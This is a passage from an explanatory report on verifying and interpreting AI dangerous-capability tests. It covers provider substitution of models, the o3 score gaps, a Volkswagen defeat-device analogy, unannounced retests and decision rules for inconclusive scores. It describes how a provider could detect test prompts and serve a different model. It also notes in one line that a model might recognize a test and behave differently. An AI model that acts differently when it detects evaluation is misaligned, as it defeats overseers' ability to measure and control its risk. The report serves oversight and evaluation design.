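Other work from 2026 reaches similar conclusions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also identifies models from very short answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the two-sample test to three unofficial resellers and broadly confirmed the mismatches another method had found. *AgentProv* (2026) examines how models use tools, which is closer to what a cyber test measures.

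### Recognizing the test

These methods work best when the provider isn't trying to evade them. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could keep a list of known test prompts, answer those with the genuine model and answer all other prompts with a different one. A provider could easily spot an account that asks for a random colour 50 times. Ordinary prompts sent once each are harder to notice, but Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

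Ristea and Mavroudis recommend spreading the requests over several accounts and locations, and keeping two sets of prompts, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public set to repeat the check. The private set changes over time. If only the private prompts show a difference, the provider has probably adapted to the public ones.

In a dangerous capability assessment, the developer may see the private prompts, because the assessor has to run them on the tested model to get reference answers. The assessor could record answers to several thousand ordinary prompts during the assessment and pick a few dozen at random after release. The developer would then have to match the tested model on the full set, because it couldn't predict which prompts would be picked. The assessor should record these answers with the system prompt and safeguards that customers will get, since a version without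 safeguards will differ from the public service even if the underlying model is the same.

Even a careful test cannot prove a model's identity. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of this kind, which show only that answers fit the reference model's distribution, from stricter checks that repeat the same random choices. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of prompts can catch a provider that has tuned its model to pass them. They recommend attestation for regulatory decisions and outside tests for continuous monitoring.

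### The two versions of OpenAI's o3

OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3 in December 2024 and released a model with the same name in April 2025. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, scored the preview at 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

According to ARC Prize, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and commercial products. Every version on sale also used less computing power than the preview. OpenAI had trained the preview, but not the released model, on part of ARC Prize's public practice set.

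Epoch AI, a research institute, found a similar gap on FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI had announced a score above 25% in December, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. The two also used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error of the difference is only about 3.7 percentage points. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

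The ARC Prize gap therefore reflects differences in both weights and settings. On FrontierMath, the settings and the choice of problems may explain much of the gap, but the weights had also changed. Outsiders could not measure each effect separately because they could not run the preview with the released model's settings.

An assessor could distinguish a change in settings from a change in weights if the developer kept the tested checkpoint. Suppose that checkpoint solved 17 of the 100 cyber tasks, and the public service later solves 30 of 100 similar ones. The assessor would run the old checkpoint with the public service's system prompt, tools and token limit. If it now solves about 30, the settings explain the rise. If it still solves about 17, the weights have probably changed.

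OpenAI's preview model was more capable than the released model, so a dangerous capability test of the preview would have tended to overstate the released model's risk.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The closest precedent is car emissions testing, in which a manufacturer submits a vehicle for a laboratory test and the approval then covers every car of that type. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The pollution controls worked fully during the test but not on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

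Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens greatly exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly met it. The measurements did not show the cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

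The European Union added road tests to its vehicle approval process in 2017. Since September 2020, member countries must also check vehicles already on the market. Each country has to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with 2 million registrations must test at least 50. The European Commission can run its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

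### Unannounced retests through customer accounts

An equivalent for AI models would be to retest the public service through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer when. The free access that the EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators after release is not enough, because the developer knows which accounts belong to the evaluators. LMArena's retest of Llama 4 did not have this problem, since anyone could download the released weights.

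A retest could work as follows:

1. A regulator or assessor opens accounts in several countries, under names that the developer cannot connect with it.
2. On random days, it sends a small identity test mixed with ordinary requests.
3. If the answers differ from the stored ones, it repeats the test from other accounts with new prompts.
4. If the difference persists, it asks the developer for an explanation and runs fresh danger tasks on the public service.

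If a developer served a different model on one day in ten, 12 tests a year on random days would have a 72% chance of including at least one of those days (1 − 0.9¹²).

The last step is necessary because an identity test does not show whether the new model is more dangerous. It is also the noisiest step. If the tested model solved 17 of 100 tasks, the public service would have to solve at least 29 of 100 fresh ones for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

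Testing a closed AI model differs from testing a car in several ways. Inspectors can take a car away and test it where the manufacturer cannot interfere. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every request and can change how the model responds at any time. Volkswagen's software had to infer from a few sensors that a test was under way, whereas a developer can use payment details, locations and months of account history. A model might also recognize a test and behave differently without the developer intending it.

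Emissions are also easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. Tests through a customer account run with the safeguards on, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability. A high score, however, would show what an ordinary customer can already achieve.

A realistic danger test looks like an attack, so the developer's filters may block the requests or close the account, and its terms of use may forbid them. Exempting known testers in advance would show the developer which accounts belong to testers, and it could then treat those accounts differently. A law could instead protect testers who identify themselves afterwards and require the developer to restore their accounts. Testers should attack only computers they control, and for biological weapons they may have to use harmless substitutes, which measure the danger less directly.

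## Deciding in advance what an ambiguous result means

An assessor can test the right checkpoint under a registered plan, confirm that the developer released the same model, and still get a score too close to the threshold to show whether the model crosses it. The decision rule, written before testing, determines what the developer must do in that case.

### A rule with three outcomes

The rule compares the threshold with a 95% confidence interval instead of with the score itself. The interval is a range calculated so that, over many tests, about 95% of such ranges contain the model's true success rate. There are three possible outcomes:

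- **Crossed:** the lower bound of the interval is above the threshold.
- **Ruled out:** the upper bound is below the threshold.
- **Inconclusive:** the threshold lies within the interval.

Suppose the model in the running example solves 14 of the 100 cyber tasks. Wilson's method, which the assessment plan names, gives the bounds as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here that comes to (0.1592 ± 0.0707) / 1.0384, or about 8.5% to 22.1%. The 20% threshold is inside this range, so the result is inconclusive. If the model solved 56 of 400 tasks, it would again score 14%, but the interval would run from about 10.9% to 17.7%, and the developer could rule out the threshold.

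Readers of the plan do not have to calculate intervals. With Wilson's method, the upper bound is below a threshold T whenever the score is below T − 1.96√(T(1 − T)/n), and the lower bound is above T whenever the score is above T plus the same amount. The plan can therefore give the outcomes as numbers of tasks solved:

| Tasks in the test | Ruled out | Inconclusive | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 or fewer | 13 to 27 | 28 or more |
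| 400 | 64 or fewer | 65 to 95 | 96 or more |
| 1,600 | 288 or fewer | 289 to 351 | 352 or more |

A model exactly at the threshold will solve 12 or fewer of 100 tasks only about one time in 40, so the rule rarely clears such a model by mistake. But the rule also gives inconclusive results for many safer models. A model with a true success rate of 10%, half the threshold, gets an inconclusive result about one time in five.

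A larger test makes inconclusive scores less common, but some will remain at any affordable size. The developer would need nearly 700 tasks to rule out the threshold with a score of 17%, and more than 6,000 with a score of 19%.

### What the interval does not cover

The calculation assumes that nobody chose the checkpoint because of its score. If a developer reports the lowest of ten scores, the interval around that score is too low. Suppose all ten checkpoints are exactly at the threshold and their scores are independent. The chance that at least one solves 12 or fewer tasks is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single checkpoint. The interval is valid only if the plan names the checkpoint beforehand, or if the assessor retests the chosen one on fresh tasks and uses only the new score.

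The tasks must also be distinct. A developer could turn 100 tasks into 400 by writing four versions of each, but a model that solves one version will usually solve the other three. If the model always solved either all four versions or none, a score of 56 out of 400 would be no more informative than 14 out of 100, and the result would still be inconclusive.

Even a valid interval covers only sampling error, the luck of which tasks were in the test and how the attempts turned out, and not weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of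 them when it had several attempts. If the first test had used 100 flaws, the interval around its score would have been about 2% to 11%, well below 71%.

The interval also does not account for the possibility that the tasks are a poor proxy for real attacks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score on one set of tasks predicts performance on similar tasks, but real attackers do not draw their tasks from a standard set. The 100 cyber tasks might leave out the step of a real attack that is easiest for a model.

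Weak elicitation can only make a score too low, so the rule needs extra protection before it clears a model.

### Choosing a safety margin

A safety margin allows for later improvements in tools by requiring the upper bound to fall below a limit lower than the threshold. Suppose outsiders with better tools raised the scores of the developer's earlier models by up to half in the months after release. A model with a true success rate of 13.3% in the developer's own test could then reach the 20% threshold when outsiders use it (13.3 × 1.5 ≈ 20). The developer should therefore rule out that a model reaches the threshold only if the upper bound is below 13.3%.

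On 400 tasks, the model could then solve at most 40, down from 64, and the earlier result of 56 would become inconclusive. On 100 tasks, it could solve at most six. The plan should fix the margin and cite the evidence for it, because a developer that can choose between factors of 1.1 and 1.5 after seeing the score can often choose the outcome.

Some gains are too large for any practical margin to cover. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose about 14-fold, and a margin that size would require an upper bound below 1.4%. But a model that solves none of 100 tasks has an upper bound of 3.7%, so a 100-task test could never rule out the threshold with that margin.

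Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They also doubt the "safety buffers" in developers' policies, because a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as its supposed warning signs. This is a good reason not to treat a "ruled out" result as proof of safety. But the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and using a margin based on past gains is better than using no margin.

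Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability. According to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise one. Anthropic also admitted at the time that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

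The next version of the policy instead required informal forecasts of how much the scores might rise with better methods and further training. Forecasts can reflect new evidence, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether they allow for enough improvement.

### Who pays when the default is wrong

The decision rule also needs a default, the action that follows from an inconclusive result. The table compares four.

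| Default | Cost if the model is safe | Cost if the model is dangerous | What the developer gains by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as crossed | The developer pays for unneeded safeguards, and customers face delays and blocked requests | Small, because the safeguards are in place | A larger and better test |
| Test more | The developer pays for the tests and any delay | The public bears it if people use the model in the meantime | Testing until a low score appears |
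| Refer to a named panel | Depends on the panel's decision | Depends on the panel's decision | Appointing sympathetic members |
| Proceed | None | The public bears it | A small, vague test |

Adding safeguards is worthwhile when the expected harm from omitting them exceeds the expected loss from adding them unnecessarily. Let C be the loss from unnecessary safeguards, H the harm that a dangerous model would do without them, and q the probability that the model is dangerous. The condition is then qH > (1 − q)C, or equivalently q > C/(C + H). If H is 50 times C, safeguards are worthwhile whenever q is above about 2%.

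Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but the developer bears much of C, while other people would bear most of H. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore wait for much stronger evidence than the public would want.

The default also affects how well the developer tests. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 30%, well above the threshold. On 100 tasks, the model has about a 70% chance of being classified as over the threshold under the three-way rule. On ten tasks, it would have to solve at least five to be classified that way, which happens only about 15% of the time. If the default is to proceed, the developer benefits from running the smaller test, but if the default is to treat the model as having crossed, the smaller test is useless to the developer because even zero out of ten is inconclusive.

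Safeguards also burden people outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI prepared to release its model Astra with extra cyber protections, it warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A strict default is therefore easier to justify if the developer can lift the safeguards once there is better evidence.

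A panel can weigh evidence that does not fit into a score, but it moves the discretion to whoever appoints its members. The rule should name the panel's members before testing, set a deadline, and state what happens if they cannot agree. For most assessments, the best default is probably to treat the model as having crossed the threshold while the developer runs a limited number of further tests.

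### Limiting further tests

Suppose the plan lets the developer add fresh tasks in batches of 100, up to a total of 500, and recalculate the interval after each batch. If a model is exactly at the threshold, each calculation has about a 5% chance of wrongly placing it above or below. Over five calculations, the chance of at least one such error rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent calculations because each one includes the results of the earlier batches.

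About half of these errors clear the model. A developer that keeps testing until the rule clears its model would therefore clear a model at the threshold about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%. With no limit on the number of looks, it would eventually clear such a model.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of looks. With five looks, each look uses a 1% level, or a 99% interval. The O'Brien–Fleming method, used in medical trials, is very strict at the first look and close to the usual limit at the last. The table shows the highest number of solved tasks that would still rule out the 20% threshold, before any safety margin.

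| Tasks so far | No correction | 99% interval at each look | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| 200 | 28 | 25 | 21 |
| 300 | 46 | 42 | 41 |
| 400 | 64 | 59 | 61 |
| 500 | 82 | 76 | 81 |

In this example's O'Brien–Fleming column, a model is cleared at a given look only if it has solved at least 19 fewer tasks than a model at the threshold would solve on average, which is 20% of the tasks so far. A model that solved 14 of the first 100 tasks and 56 of the first 400 would be cleared at the fourth look under either correction.

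These limits apply only if the checkpoint and settings stay the same throughout. If the developer retrains the model after a bad batch, it should start a new assessment with new tasks, and the old result should stay on the register. The rule for the running example could then read:

1. After an inconclusive result, the developer applies the stronger safeguards at once.
2. It may test up to four more batches of 100 fresh tasks within 30 days, using the O'Brien–Fleming limits recalculated for the safety margin.
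3. If a look rules out the threshold, the developer may remove the safeguards once the assessor has confirmed the count.
4. If the fifth look is inconclusive or the 30 days run out, the developer treats the model as having crossed the threshold until a new registered assessment rules it out.

### Anthropic's precautionary step in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its written policy treated an inconclusive result the same way as a crossed threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold and apply the next set of safeguards.

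A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger safeguards. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic then decided to apply those safeguards to its next leading model even if the company had not yet established that they were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

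One trial shows how unclear the evidence was. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. *Primers • Claude 4* gives the average scores as 25% ± 13% without Claude and 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4. The second score is 2.53 times the first, which is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk.

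The score was below the line, but the groups were too small to show that the true effect was also below it. If the true averages were at the near ends of those two ranges, 38% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.3. At the far ends, 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. This result would be inconclusive under the three-way rule, whereas a rule that compared only the score with the line would have cleared the model. Anthropic judged 2.53 close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

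Anthropic therefore had the default in writing before the result, and followed it. But it was also applying the default to its own model, since the policy gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to release models. Another replied that the two officers only approve or reject a report arguing that the model is below the threshold. This limits their discretion, but they still judge whether the argument is good enough.

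In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic acknowledged that the company was uncertain about the risk. Anthropic also called activating the safeguards provisional. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, it reserved the right to remove them if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It set no deadline for deciding and did not specify what evidence would be enough. A complete rule would have included both, since a developer can also use discretion in lifting a precaution.

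### OpenAI's ratings and the Astra decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two relevant levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. Before OpenAI had a result, *Strengthening cyber resilience* announced a general default for the lower level, committing the company to planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it "treated as High", a description that can apply even if a developer hasn't established that the model is High.

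The decision on Astra came in two stages. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

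OpenAI reached this conclusion a few days after the evaluations behind it. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended its monitoring, and paused internal Astra workloads that did not meet the new security requirements. Many of these workloads were still on hold as of 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, but that pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so the uncertainty about Astra does not explain all the delay.

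Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

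On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI also judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with access to the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a group of testers.

The company therefore acted on the uncertainty before resolving it, as a cautious default would require. But to explain its decision, it cited the definition of Critical and no written rule for unclear results. It also decided for itself when the evidence was sufficient. The framework's definition allows this because it does not specify how many systems count as "many". A developer could reduce that freedom by naming ten systems before testing and stating how many the model must break into.

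OpenAI did publish a precise default for a smaller decision. If its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the report is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

| Decision | Was the default in writing beforehand? | Who applied it? |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Yes, treat as crossed | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
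| High cyber rating in February 2026 | In part, as a general plan for each new model | OpenAI |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical for Astra | OpenAI cited no such rule | OpenAI |
| Unresolved monitoring alert | Yes, pause after 30 minutes | OpenAI's safety, security and research teams |

No outside body applied the default in any of these cases. All the decisions listed led to more caution, so they do not show how either company would treat an inconclusive result when the cautious choice would mean giving up a major release.

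### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

A written default is of limited use if its author can withdraw it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider that the company would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

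Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: the evidence about thresholds was much more ambiguous than the company had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

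The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but it commits to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other cases.

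Under version 3.4, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so neither commitment to delay applies if the company is unsure. Under version 2.2, by contrast, uncertainty about a threshold counted against the model.

Such uncertainty is already common. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to write sabotage risk reports for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible precaution, but it was a separate promise that did not follow from the policy's default.

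Anthropic has also revised the threshold itself twice since February. In April, it clarified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if progress was steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic gave its reasons for both changes, and the threshold is hard to define. But a developer could use such a revision to turn an inconclusive result into a reassuring one.

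The timing of an amendment can raise the same doubt. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the security standard so that those safeguards no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that misusers were more likely to trick the public model than to steal its weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic had presumably begun testing the model by then, and an outsider could not tell whether the approaching release had influenced the change.

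The February rewrite drew harsher criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic did publish and explain the new text, and it kept the old versions online so anyone can compare them. But it can change the policy without outside approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

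A developer that wants others to rely on its default could give up some of this freedom. It could promise that an amendment will apply only to models it has not yet begun to test, or agree in a contract with an assessor or a large customer that the registered version governs the current assessment. Such a contract would still let the developer adopt a weaker rule for its next model, and preventing that would require a law.

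### Judgment and written overrides

Anthropic's experience also supports leaving these decisions to judgment. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, because knowing the answers is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

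A fixed rule can also commit the developer to the wrong test. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, it argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A plan for the Astra assessment written in the spring, for example, could not have included flaws disclosed that summer. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg ask how Anthropic got from its biology test results to the ASL-3 decision, and whether such tests measure the danger at all.

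These are strong arguments against relying on a single score, but a default is still needed, and it will decide more cases if the evidence is often mixed. A developer can also plan for a test that becomes too easy. The rule could state that a score above 90% on a knowledge test is inconclusive about real danger, and that the developer must register a replacement test before running it.

For cases nobody foresaw, the rule can allow overrides, which are decisions to depart from its result for stated reasons. Suppose the model in the running example solves 30 of 100 tasks, which counts as crossing the threshold, and the assessor then finds the answers to 15 of them in the training data. It would be reasonable to set the result aside and test again on fresh tasks. Or suppose the model solves only eight tasks but carries out a working attack during open exploration. Under the rule, that score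 would mean the model had not crossed the threshold, and an override should reverse that finding.

The deviation log should include each override, with the result under the rule, any dissent and a date for review. The approval needed can depend on whether the override adds safeguards or allows a release. Either the developer's safety lead or the assessor could impose extra safeguards alone, because a mistake would waste money and time. Releasing a model against the rule should need the agreement of both the assessor and the named panel, and the developer should publish the reasons before the release. If a developer overrides its rule in favour of release in three assessments out of four, readers will see that the rule hardly constrains it.

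Amendments need a stricter limit than overrides, because an override affects one model while an amendment affects every later one. The developer should be able to change the threshold, the margin or the default only before anyone has seen a score from the model being tested. If it finds a fault in the rule after that, it can override the result for the current model and amend the rule for the next.
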